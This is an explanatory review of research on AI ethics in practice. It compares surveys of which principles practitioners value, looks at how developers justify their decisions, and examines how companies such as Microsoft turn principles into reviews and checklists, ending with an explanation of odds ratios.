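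Respondents then rated how important seven of the values were for particular systems, such as a bank's software for rejecting loan applicants or a streaming company's film recommender. Practitioners rated most of them, including fairness, lower than the public did. The gap for fairness was only about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale after the researchers adjusted for the type of system and respondents' backgrounds.

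These results are compatible because picking five values means comparing values with one another. For example, a practitioner might rate fairness 3 out of 5 and safety and performance 2 each, while a member of the public rates fairness 4 and the other two 5. The practitioner would put fairness first despite rating it lower than the member of the public does.

Finally, respondents said which of two conflicting values developers should prioritise. All three groups tended to put privacy above fairness or performance, and safety above autonomy or transparency. So although practitioners often chose fairness as one of their five values, they tended to favour privacy when the two conflicted.

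Respondents were most evenly divided between fairness and performance. The public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned towards fairness, but that lean was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other factors, including political views. Liberal-leaning respondents favoured fairness more, and they made up 52% of the practitioners and 26% of the public. Respondents preferred performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, but fairness for loans and advertising.

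Later papers tend to report only one of these results. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025), which put the same questions to language models, reports the choices, listing practitioners' top five as fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports the ratings, stating that practitioners value responsible AI less than the public does. A reader who saw only one of these summaries would get a misleading picture of the study.

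### Agreement, awareness and problems at work

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, asked 99 practitioners and lawmakers (a group that included lawyers) in 20 countries to rate the significance of each of 21 principles. Transparency had the most support, at 77.8%, followed by accountability at 71.7% and privacy at 69.7%. Respondents rated each principle separately, so they could endorse nearly all of them without having to choose.

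Khan and colleagues rank fairness seventh among practitioners and fifth among lawmakers, and suggest that practitioners may not know how to interpret it technically. The ranks are hard to interpret because tied principles share a rank, so fairness is seventh even though 17 of the 21 principles had more support from practitioners. The margins were small, however. Fairness had 39 supporters, and sustainability, in second place, had 45.

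It is also unclear whether practitioners supported fairness less than lawmakers did. Of the 29 lawmakers, 21 (72%) endorsed it. The paper's table lists 52 practitioners, which would put their support at 75%, but 52 and 29 do not add up to the total of 99 respondents. If the other 70 respondents were all practitioners, their support would be 56%.

Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in the Age of AI*, asked 100 practitioners which of Australia's eight principles they were aware of and let them tick as many as they liked. Privacy protection and security came first, with 18.03% of all ticks. The percentages fit a total of 355 ticks, which would mean that 64 people ticked privacy, 53 each ticked reliability and human-centred values, 45 accountability, 43 fairness and 42 transparency. Another 12 ticked "All". Accountability, fairness and transparency are so close that their order means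 little.

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, 307 of whom had experience developing AI. Among those 307, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with privacy, 89% with transparency and 88% with accountability. They said they considered privacy most in their development work, followed by transparency.

Olson and colleagues asked 217 software practitioners, not all of whom worked on AI, which ethical issues were present in their employers' software. About half gave details, which the researchers sorted into 164 items. Privacy accounted for 42 of these, accessibility for 19, accountability for 18 and transparency for 14. These counts measure problems rather than priorities. A team that cared a great deal about privacy might report no privacy problems because it had already fixed them.

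| Survey | Who answered | What they did | What came out highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 140 practitioners, plus two comparison groups | Picked five of 12 values | Fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, in Yamani and colleagues' reading |
| Khan and colleagues | 99 practitioners and lawmakers | Rated 21 principles | Transparency, accountability, privacy |
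| Pant and colleagues | 100 practitioners | Ticked the principles they were aware of | Privacy, then reliability and human-centred values |
| Baldwin and colleagues | 307 people with AI development experience | Rated their familiarity with nine principles | Privacy, transparency, accountability |
| Olson and colleagues | 217 software practitioners | Reported ethical issues at work | Privacy, accessibility, accountability |

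### Why fairness and transparency move up and down

The samples differ in ways that probably affect the results. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of their 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people who already followed debates about responsible AI. Pant and colleagues found 83 of their 100 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 71 of the 100 had no more than two years' experience in AI development. In Khan's survey, 29% of respondents were legal practitioners.

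Practitioners' priorities also vary by job role and location. Baldwin and colleagues found that AI managers considered human rights, non-discrimination and fairness in their work, while quality assurance and information security staff considered little besides privacy. Fairness would therefore probably rank higher in a survey that reached more managers. Europeans in the study considered privacy, democracy and the rule of law more than participants elsewhere did. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed only people in the United States.

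People's answers also depend on which AI systems they have in mind. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) asked developers to pick five of eight principles for the AI tools they use at work. Reliability and safety came first at 85%, while 77% picked privacy and security and 72% picked transparency. Fairness and inclusiveness were each picked by 32%, compared with the 62.5% expected from random choice. A tool that helps a programmer find a bug seldom decides anything about the groups that fairness metrics compare, so the low figure for fairness does not show that these developers would neglect it in a loan system. One respondent thought all the principles were important but asked, "at which stage?"

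A principle's rank can shift several places depending on how researchers word their list of principles and how long the list is. In Pant's survey, "fairness" meant an "inclusive and accessible system", whereas Jakesch and colleagues defined it mainly as equal treatment and listed inclusiveness separately. Khan and colleagues separated transparency from explainability, which Jobin and colleagues had counted together. Of the 21 principles on Khan's list, transparency had the most supporters among practitioners (52) and explainability the fewest (38). So practitioners can appear to care most or least about much the same principle, depending on which word the researchers use.

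### What a supplied definition hides

Researchers supply definitions so that respondents answer the same question. Jakesch and colleagues tested theirs in four pilot studies and replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" because participants had not understood the original term well. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024), another survey of practitioners, defined every principle to create "a shared understanding", and *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study, reuses Jakesch's definitions. Supplying definitions makes answers easier to compare, but it leaves out how respondents themselves would define the principles.

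In Jakesch's question about fairness, for example, respondents read that a fair AI system "treats all people equally", does not reinforce stereotypes, and works equally well whatever a person's race, gender, sexual orientation or ability. They then rated how important it was for the system, such as the bank's loan software, to be fair.

Of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, one thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, another compared accuracy between groups, and a third removed gender and city from the data. If they had answered this survey question, all three could have agreed with the definition and sincerely chosen "extremely important", yet they might approve quite different loan systems.

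The definition also does not specify how to measure equal treatment. The lender in the earlier loan example treats its two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Respondents have to decide for themselves which measure matters, and their ratings do not show which one they chose.

When respondents picked their five values, they saw a definition only if they moved the cursor over the word. Some may therefore have picked "fairness" with their own meaning in mind and later rated it by the researchers' definition. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how groups interpret the values differently. In the 2023 version of their paper, Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that participants might have understood the survey differently from one another.

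Asking an open question before giving the definition, such as "What would you check before calling this system fair?", would reveal some of these differences. The answers would take longer to analyse, and many respondents might skip the question.

### What practitioners mean by privacy

Privacy ranks high more consistently, and other studies support this. Pant and colleagues cite a set of ten case studies in which privacy was the only principle that participants in every case discussed. Their review describes an earlier survey in which AI experts put responsibility first and privacy protection second. But practitioners who agree that privacy matters can still mean different things by it.

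Many practitioners seem to use "privacy" to mean keeping data secure. Baldwin and colleagues found that information security and privacy staff concentrated on traditional measures such as encryption and access control. Twelve of Olson's respondents worried about the handling of sensitive data, such as health records, and the risk of breaches. Some practitioners also include their employers' secrets. When Baldwin and colleagues asked people why their companies did not use AI in development, one feared that a language model would repeat a company's proprietary information to other users. The researchers counted this concern under security and privacy, though it is about protecting a business rather than a person.

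Practitioners may also think of privacy as compliance with data protection law, but the surveys support this only indirectly. Baldwin and colleagues connect Europeans' attention to privacy with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. In Pant's survey, respondents most often said they knew about AI ethics because of workplace rules and policies. People who learn about privacy from such rules could easily come to see it as a list of obligations, but neither team asked respondents what they meant by privacy.

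Answers to Olson's survey suggest a concept of privacy broader than legal compliance. Only one respondent mentioned the difficulty of keeping up with data protection law. Eight said companies encouraged teams to gather more data than they had disclosed, five described companies sharing or selling data without users' consent, and ten objected to how much data companies collected and stored. However, the researchers asked about ethical problems, so a practitioner who equated privacy with compliance, and whose employer complied, would have had no privacy problem to report.

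Privacy principles include security and legal duties but usually cover more than these. Australia's principle, as Pant and colleagues worded it for their survey, requires respect for privacy rights as well as data security. Under Jakesch's definition, which draws on several published guidelines, developers should collect as little sensitive data as possible, tell people about it and obtain their consent. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the OECD places privacy under respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

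Philosophers often start from the relationship in which someone shared the information. Under Helen Nissenbaum's influential theory of contextual integrity, information should flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist, but not with an employer. Sending the results to the employer would be inappropriate even if encryption kept the transfer secure.

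The exam-monitoring software from earlier sections shows how these concepts can lead to different judgments. Suppose the firm encrypts its videos, deletes them after 30 days and asks each student to tick a consent box, but the camera shows students' bedrooms to strangers and a student who refuses cannot sit the exam. A security engineer might find nothing wrong. Nissenbaum's account would raise the question of whether a university should see the bedroom at all. A careful lawyer might object too, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, a requirement that a compliance checklist can miss.

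This range of meanings may help explain why practitioners in Pant's survey disagreed about how hard privacy is to follow. Privacy was among the principles they most often called very challenging (26%), but it was also the one they most often called not at all challenging (12%). Encrypting a database is a familiar task with a clear end point, but deciding whether to collect the data at all is harder, especially when a product depends on it.

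Consent also works poorly when data concerns several people. Someone who gives a company their genetic data also reveals something about their siblings, who have not consented. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* associates "group privacy", the interest that relatives and networks share in data about them, with the African ethical tradition of Ubuntu, in which people become persons through community.

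Stronger privacy can also make unfairness harder to find, as with the lender that deleted group membership from its data. Jakesch and colleagues told respondents that treating everyone equally might require collecting more sensitive data, and most still preferred privacy.

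## What do practitioners reason from when they make a decision?

A practitioner who ranks fairness or privacy highly in a survey may never mention either when deciding what to build. In interviews about particular decisions, people who make AI systems talk more about what customers want, what the law allows and what counts as good engineering. These reasons can be ethical, though an ethicist might not recognize them as such. A product manager may defer to customers out of respect for their choices, and an engineer may test a product thoroughly out of a sense of duty to the people who will use it.

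### The word "ethics"

Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies. All six called ethics useful but said their companies' AI development took no account of it, and they did not agree on what the word meant. The paper-plant company's technology officer avoided it as a word "that everyone understands in their own way", which lets people feel it has nothing to do with their work. The healthcare company's development lead thought AI was not yet advanced enough to need much ethical thought, except perhaps at Google and a few other companies. Someone who thinks ethics is about very capable machines may not notice an ethical question in a decision about patients' records.

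The development lead also said that medical regulations were so strict that the team thought about ethics "even less". Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and to become more aware of them. The lead's remark supports the first claim, but it suggests that regulation can also make developers less aware of ethical issues.

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) reports a different view of the law from Silicon Valley, based on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Fifteen of them had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs. One interviewee defined ethics as whatever lies outside regulation, and another called it "doing the right thing when the wrong thing is possible or easy and legal". The healthcare lead thought the law had already taken care of ethics, whereas these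 two thought ethics began where the law stopped. People with these two views could agree on what the law required and still disagree about whether a team that complied had anything left to discuss.

Other interviewees treated ethics as a way to limit risk. One said ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. An ethics consultant connected ethics with product quality, arguing that a program can run without errors and still not "work" if its makers do not understand its effects on society.

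In 2022, a researcher interviewed 40 AI developers from around the world, and 17 of them considered their occupation neither ethical nor unethical. They said the field was new and had grown so fast that nobody had examined the question. Many also described algorithms as neutral tools. Yet some of the technical choices they described were clearly ethical, such as how much safety to give up for more fairness.

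### Company, customer and project

Vakkuri and colleagues list 41 pairs of a person and a concern, such as the healthcare lead's concern about harm, with one or more drivers for each.

| Driver | Times listed |
|---|---|
| Company need | 21 |
| Customer need | 12 |
| Project need | 7 |
| Professionalism | 6 |
| Money or market position | 5 |
| Law or regulation | 4 |
| Personal | 2 |
| No clear driver | 9 |

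"Company need" is too broad to reveal much, since it could cover anything from a company's reputation to a manager's conscience. The four mentions of law are more informative, because three came from the healthcare company and one from the vehicle company, and both work in heavily regulated industries.

Both personal motives were concerns about possible harm. The healthcare lead had acted on this concern, but the senior data scientist at the software firm, who shared it, had taken no action that the researchers recognised. The vehicle company's head of AI development had no clear motive but was still working to reduce harm. In this small group, a personal motive was neither necessary nor enough for someone to take precautions.

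### Three patterns of reasoning

*From Values to Frameworks*, a paper from December 2025 by Theodore Roberts and Bahram Zarrin, looks more closely at how practitioners justify their decisions. It reports half-hour interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents. Each interviewee worked through three hypothetical cases with ten parts in all, explaining what they would do and why. The cases became more serious as they went on:

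- **Sales.** An agent told to make as many sales as possible brings in so many that every salesperson earns the maximum bonus. It turns out to use pushy but legal tactics copied from effective human sellers. Should each customer be able to turn the pressure up or down?
- **Scheduling.** An agent gives some workers more jobs than others.
- **Purchasing.** An agent starts counting the cost of suppliers' emissions, which raises a customer's costs. The customer thinks this is a bug. Interviewees answered as an employee, then as an executive choosing the default setting, and finally as a citizen.

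Most people rarely weighed the 12 values from the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, such as fairness and autonomy, even though the interviewer had told them at the start that the cases were about those values. The researchers had expected people to weigh them, but the answers fell into three other patterns.

Practitioners who gave customer-centred answers appealed to the law, business interests and the customer's right to decide. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Those who gave design-centred answers relied on safeguards, feedback and human review, and another software engineer insisted that a person must make the final decision. Those who gave ethics-centred answers, such as the product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," appealed openly to morality or the good of society.

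These patterns can lead to different decisions in the scheduling case. The paper's charts show which pattern people used at each step but not what they decided, so the answers below are illustrations.

| What the interviewee learns | Customer-centred answer | Design-centred answer | Ethics-centred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent favours some workers, and the preference may reinforce itself. Correcting it would make scheduling less efficient. | Explain the trade-off and let each customer choose | Limit the imbalance and monitor it | Correct it if workers lose out unfairly, even at some cost |
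| Customers use the agent's recommendations to help decide bonuses, promotions and dismissals. | Leave this to customers, within the law | Warn that the agent was not built for this, and require human review | Object, because people's livelihoods now depend on the agent's preferences |
| The agent favours men, younger workers and people without children. | Warn customers about lawsuits and unhappy staff | Find the inputs responsible, change them and test again | Stop it, whatever customers want |
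| Workers accuse the company of discrimination in the press. The agent had passed every required review. | Act fast to protect customers' trust | Find out why the reviews missed the problem | Put right a wrong that existed before the publicity |

By the third step, all three people might decide to change the agent. One interviewee, an applied scientist, said that a correlation with gender, parental status or age "shows that it is unfair". A customer-centred colleague might agree to the change because of the legal risk, but would have less reason to act if the pattern were lawful and no customer minded. The press reports would probably affect this colleague's answer most. They would matter less to the applied scientist, because the agent treats the workers no worse than it did the day before.

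Ethics-centred reasoning also has gaps. People can recognise that the pattern is unfair without knowing how to remove it. The agent favours people who start at a certain time and accept irregular hours and overtime. Making it ignore start times might achieve little, because willingness to work overtime could still distinguish parents from other people. Customers may also know things the supplier does not, for example, that some parents asked for fewer evening jobs. A product manager similarly said that customers are often "closer to the decision-making process". The researchers recommend that teams include people who reason in each of the three ways.

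Most interviewees each favoured one pattern of reasoning. The product manager who said that something can be legal and still wrong gave ethics-centred answers in eight of the ten parts. Another product manager usually reasoned from customers' interests and made an ethical argument in the sales case only because it suited the company and its customers in the long run. Technical staff tended towards design-centred reasoning, while people in product and project roles were split between customer-centred and ethics-centred reasoning. With only 11 interviewees, this is weak evidence of a link between job role and reasoning.

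Another weakness of the study is that interviewees were deciding what an imaginary company should do, so their choices had no consequences for them. They were also asked to assume that everyone had given informed consent, as far as the law required, and that whoever set up the system fully understood it. Real decisions are often hard because one of these assumptions is false. The paper recommends that future studies have more than one person sort the answers. It appears to place one engineering manager in two categories, giving the manager's remarks as examples of design-centred reasoning and later stating that the same person "remained Customer-focused". The manager may have reasoned differently at different points, but the paper does not explain this.

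The categories also overlap, since the paper associates both customer-centred and design-centred reasoning with compliance. More importantly, an answer counts as ethics-centred if it explicitly mentions morality or the greater good. An engineer who felt a duty to protect the workers but spoke only about safeguards would count as design-centred. The researchers acknowledge that answers in the other two categories can be supported by ethical arguments. The study is therefore better evidence of how practitioners talk than of how many have moral reasons for their decisions.

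### Where the reasons come from

Practitioners learn much of what counts as a good reason from the people around them. Of the 40 developers interviewed in 2022, 27 said that at some point in the previous five years they had not known the ethical thing to do while working with data or a model. When the researcher asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 named colleagues, 11 named their managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. Only one mentioned the community the system affected, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics. Ten of the 40 thought the purpose of their occupation depended on the industry, so a developer would aim for health in a hospital and justice in a law firm.

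Metcalf and colleagues describe three beliefs that shape how technology companies deal with ethics. One is meritocracy, the idea that success shows ability. Companies that think they have hired the best people may trust them to handle ethical questions too. Engineers then judge which harms are realistic, and companies can dismiss critics who do not understand the technology. The engineers may well be right about what the software can do, but they can't work out from that how a schedule affects a single parent.

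The researchers also found technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical fixes. A management consultant told them that a company would have no problem with its AI if it had curated its data, checked it for fairness and recorded where the data came from. Those steps would help with the scheduling agent's preference for men, but they would not settle whether customers should use its recommendations when deciding whom to dismiss.

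Metcalf and colleagues call the third belief market fundamentalism. Interviewees felt that ethics work had to fit within what the market would allow, and that a company with stricter rules than its competitors would be at a disadvantage. Some company officers regard their duty to shareholders as an ethical obligation, because they have promised to look after other people's money and would be spending it if they gave up profits for a personal cause. This is a reasonable objection to private generosity at shareholders' expense, but a poor defence of a product that harms people, since shareholders have no right to profits made that way.

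Shared ways of reasoning can also mislead careful people. Metcalf and colleagues compare the technology industry to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had followed sensible procedures for assessing risk but had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal. NASA had at least defined the losses it would not tolerate, such as the death of a crew, but Metcalf and colleagues argue that technology companies have no such formal limits.

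Profession affects what practitioners reason from, even among people who have openly chosen a moral cause. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking. One, whose organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be exploited, feared exposing a victim. This developer designed the chatbot on the assumption that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, and saw stored personal information as a danger to the user. An investigator who worked with dark web data was more worried about failing to find victims, thought human rights violations overrode privacy, and cared about data protection law only as a duty to keep the data secure.

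Another interviewee, who built tools for police and border agencies, accepted limits on identifying individuals as "completely justified for human rights", even though the limits made investigations harder. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that this person's academic background may explain the difference. By contrast, when they asked someone involved in data-driven investigations whether the indicators might lead to racial profiling, the interviewee had almost nothing to say. This person seemed to have no ready way of thinking about profiling, and did not defend it.

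### Ethics in other words?

Researchers who studied managers faced the same problem long before anyone interviewed AI developers. In *The Nature of Managerial Moral Standards*, Bird and Waters identified seven moral standards that managers referred to when they described difficult questions at work. These included honesty, fair treatment, responsibility to the organisation and respect for law. An appeal to the law or the company's interests can therefore express a sincerely held moral standard.

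Managers often avoid moral language even when they act for moral reasons, and talk as if they were only being practical, as Bird and Waters described in *The Moral Muteness of Managers* (1989). In a later experiment, 195 working adults replied to an unethical request from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate. Most did not call it unethical, whoever made it.

This reluctance may depend on culture. *The moral muteness of managers*, a later study with a similar title, compared 14 British and 17 German managers in food retail and energy between 2002 and 2004. The British managers stressed that they were morally neutral, while the Germans tended to use moral arguments about the environment and often gave them more weight than financial ones. A study that classifies people by their vocabulary could therefore record ethical reasoning more often in Germany than in Britain, even if managers in both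 countries would make the same decisions.

People can use moral vocabulary without acting for moral reasons. According to *The uses of moral talk* (1989), managers also used it to rationalise morally doubtful behaviour. Better evidence is whether people still act on a reason when doing so leaves them worse off in some way.

For *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (2022), Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues held three workshops in 2021 with 19 people who worked with AI, recruited through personal contacts. Most participants started from technical robustness, meaning that the system worked and was fit for its purpose. Some gave ethical reasons for this, but most emphasised the project's success or the need to avoid fines. These motives all support the same tests, except when a test is expensive and nobody outside the team is likely to notice if it is skipped.

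Two participants had left jobs over such conflicts. One felt that the company was selling a poor product to customers who did not understand what they were buying. The other spent about six months trying to persuade an employer to stop relying on flawed research, and then resigned. Both objected to bad work without needing a set of AI principles. They treated good engineering as a professional duty. Business prudence does not explain their decisions well, since staying would have been easier. One of the 40 developers interviewed in 2022 drew a milder link between good engineering and ethics, taking well-documented code as a sign that its author thought about other people.

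The participant who left over the poor product seems, from the paper's labels, to be the one who argued most strongly that technology companies should not have to protect vulnerable users. The two positions are consistent if adults should make their own choices but companies must not exploit their ignorance, which is a recognisable form of respect for autonomy. Another participant disagreed, arguing that most people do not want to make such decisions and would rather have governments and companies look after them. Philosophers have the same disagreement about paternalism, so both participants were reasoning about ethics.

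Respect for customers works less well when the customer is not the person affected. The company that buys the scheduling agent can adjust it, but the workers cannot. *From Values to Frameworks* reproduces a definition of autonomy from Jakesch and colleagues, under which a system should preserve or increase people's "control over their lives". Giving an employer more settings to adjust might reduce that control for its staff. A supplier that says it respects the customer's autonomy may be siding with the more powerful party.

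Deferring to the law more plausibly gives the workers a say, at least in a democracy, where they can vote for lawmakers. A supplier that imposed its own moral views on every customer would not be accountable to anyone for them. But laws can be slow or weakly enforced, and some workshop participants said their organisations cared only about what was legal. Someone who respects the law because it protects people has a reason to protect them where the law doesn't, unlike someone who only wants to avoid a fine.

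Vocabulary can also change the outcome. In the sales case, complaints rise and customers leave because the agent pressures people into buying. Suppose an engineer thinks this is wrong but argues only that the company is losing customers, because colleagues will take that argument seriously. The company could then train the agent to pressure only people who are unlikely to leave. This would solve the problem the engineer raised, and colleagues might be puzzled that the engineer still objected.

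## How does a company turn a principle into someone's task?

An engineer who thinks a sales agent is too pushy has to find an argument that colleagues will accept. Large companies turn their principles into policies, forms and reviews to make ethics depend less on one person's persuasiveness. Each step makes a principle easier to act on, but also involves somebody deciding what the principle will cover.

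### From a principle to a launch decision

Microsoft has published many of its internal documents, so readers can follow a principle through the company. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The fairness principle is that AI systems should treat all people fairly.

The next layer is the Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy that divides principles into goals and goals into numbered requirements. Under the first accountability goal in the 2022 version, Microsoft requires every team building an AI system to complete an impact assessment early, typically while deciding what the product is for. The team then reviews the assessment with designated reviewers. They resemble Bovens's forum because they can question the team, but they act for the company, so a team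 could meet this requirement without answering to anyone the system might harm.

Microsoft's assessment is a form with a table where the team lists, for each intended use, the system's stakeholders and the potential benefits and harms for each one. The company's guide to the form has a section on fairness and another on "restricted uses". According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI defines these uses and periodically updates them.

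Microsoft (2022) gives its speech-to-text software as an example of fairness work. The company learned to bring in experts early, partly to understand why the software's performance varied, and had to work out how to collect data from communities respectfully. It recorded its approach in the Standard. Fairness here largely meant how well the software worked for different speakers. That definition is sensible for dictation, but it does not cover whether an employer should use the software to monitor staff phone calls.

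The table below follows an imaginary dictation product through similar steps.

| Step | Who decides | What "fair" has come to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Company leaders | Treating all people fairly |
| Policy | Central responsible AI office | Working about equally well for different groups |
| Impact assessment | Product team | Working about equally well for the groups on the team's list |
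| Testing | Data scientists | Similar error rates for the groups with enough recordings |
| Launch review | Reviewers and managers | A gap small enough to release |

Every step is defensible, but a group left out at an early step is unlikely to be added later. People who stammer might be missing from the team's list because nobody thought of them, or from the test because the team had too few recordings. The reviewers would then see no sign in the figures that anyone was missing.

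Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) found that practitioners had trouble choosing performance metrics, deciding which groups to focus on and collecting the data to compare those groups. They also found that business needs led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal tool that gathers the Standard's requirements in one place for review before release. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", which get closer scrutiny, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day, between July 2025 and June 2026. These totals don't show how often a review changed a product. Refusals are better evidence that reviewers have power, because the company loses business by refusing. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach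 to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft turned down a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition.

### Checklists that teams rewrite

Many companies use checklists to bring principles into daily work. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) start with the example of airline pilots who missed critical actions because they skipped or bundled checklist items they thought were redundant. The researchers therefore designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies.

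Most of these practitioners had no formal process for fairness. Problems came to light by chance, often because one person kept raising them. One participant described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Participants hoped a checklist would let people raise concerns without looking like troublemakers. They wanted it to follow the stages of development, so they could use it at points where they already paused. Many existing checklists were organized by principle instead.

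The practitioners also saw risks in the checklist. One feared that "highly procedural processes" would produce "really procedural understandings of fairness", and another said teams could easily game any item with a numerical target. The researchers left out numerical thresholds and used instructions such as "scrutinize" and "define fairness criteria", which are meant to start a discussion. This makes the checklist harder to game but leaves each team to decide when it has finished.

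For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio and colleagues asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt that checklist to their own work. Participants mostly expected product managers to decide which items applied, with advice from data scientists. A few also wanted to involve outside experts, such as nurses and clinicians on a health project.

One participant wanted to add fairness to the existing privacy review because colleagues were tired of reviews. This would save time, but the researchers warn that reviewers could then treat fairness as merely part of privacy. In the dictation example, they might check that speakers had consented to the recordings and never compare error rates.

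The same participant loved an item about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to ask, "What's something actionable?" The researchers point out that project management software suits well-defined, one-time tasks. A question about power is hard to enter as a task, so a busy team may drop it or replace it with something easier to complete.

Rewriting a principle can also make it clearer. A data science manager said they discussed the checklist with a team at the start of each project. If someone later objected that a model included race or gender, the manager could remind them that the team had kept it to measure the model's effects on different groups. This contradicts the common belief that deleting such attributes makes a model fair. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) describes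 a data scientist who worked with user-experience researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations in healthcare. The data scientist said such work showed how a model might unintentionally harm users.

Adapting the checklist did not settle who would act on the results. Participants were unsure who could decide that an item was complete, or who had the authority to stop a launch if a test found a large gap between groups.

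### Decoupling and ethics washing

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between what an organisation says it does and what its staff do or achieve. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a school principal who introduces a plan to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

Decoupling can separate policy from practice, as when a company requires fairness tests but the team building its dictation software never runs them. It can also separate means from ends, as when the team runs every test and files every form but the software still fails people who stammer. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics especially prone to the second kind, because outcomes such as fairness are hard to measure and the public is likely to condemn a company that openly ignores its own policy.

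"Ethics washing" is the more serious accusation that a company exaggerates its concern for ethics to improve its reputation. A policy can become decoupled without that motive, for example because nobody has time to carry it out. An honest company and a cynical one can publish the same principles, so the accusation should be judged by whether regular practice follows.

One director told Ali and colleagues that there had never been a need to consult the company's fairness team, because the company was "well-managed" and fairness problems rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised the director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. This looks like decoupling, but the director may have sincerely believed that the company's ordinary launch reviews were enough.

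### Gatekeepers or guardrails?

Product managers do much of the work of carrying out a principle, because they set a team's priorities and coordinate the engineers, designers and others who build a product. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied how product managers see their role in using generative AI responsibly in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people through Prolific, just over half of them American. All the survey respondents had said they worked in product management, but only 49% described their role as product manager, and 24% worked in product marketing. Google funded the research.

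Earlier studies found that engineers, designers and ethics staff regard product managers as gatekeepers, who can decide whether an ethical concern holds up a launch. The product managers more often saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards set by people above them. One said so many teams handled a product before release that "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". The researchers ask who ultimately decides if engineers think product managers do and product managers think their own managers do.

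Both descriptions could fit the same person. A product manager who cannot commission an outside audit may still be able to delay the dictation software for a week while the team collects more recordings. People also have a reason to play down their power over something that might go wrong, and their colleagues have a reason to exaggerate it. The researchers did not watch anyone at work, so the interviews cannot show how much power product managers really had.

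The survey asked which responsible AI practices people had adopted.

| Practice | Share of 303 respondents |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking responsible AI training | 42.6% |
| Asking about the data or model | 38.3% |
| Building in transparency, such as documentation | 30.7% |
| Using explainability methods | 30.4% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
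| Adversarial testing (trying to make the system misbehave) | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

Smith and colleagues class privacy, transparency and asking about the data or model as low-resource actions, which individuals can take themselves, and the other five practices as high-resource actions, which depend on the organisation. The percentages do not show how thoroughly anyone did these things. The researchers note that considering privacy could mean just reading a model's terms of service or, more likely, having an AI tool summarise them.

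About 77% of respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge. The exact figure is doubtful because 27% ticked "None" for the same question, which brings the total above 100%. Either some people ticked both or one figure is wrong. The interviews still support the general finding. One product manager said people did not know what to test or how to think about risk, and that promotions depended on releasing products.

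### What "fourteen times more likely" means

The study's abstract states that leadership commitment and organisational principles make some responsible practices "up to fourteen times more likely", which misdescribes the results. The highest figure for leadership commitment is 4.42, and the highest for stated principles is 7.06, for taking training. The figure of 14.44 is for the link between adversarial testing and having a generative AI policy.

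All these figures are odds ratios, which are not the same as how many times more likely something is. The odds of doing something are the probability of doing it divided by the probability of not doing it:

odds = p / (1 − p)

An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If 5% of people at companies without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. With an odds ratio of 14.44, the odds for people at companies with a policy would be about 0.76, which is a probability of 0.76 / 1.76, or 43%. They would therefore be between eight and nine times as likely to do the testing, rather than fourteen times.

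The difference is larger for common practices. If 30% of people at companies without stated principles took training, an odds ratio of 7.06 would mean that 75% did at companies with them, only two and a half times as many. The starting percentages in both examples are invented. The estimate of 14.44 is probably imprecise, because only about 43 respondents reported any adversarial testing.

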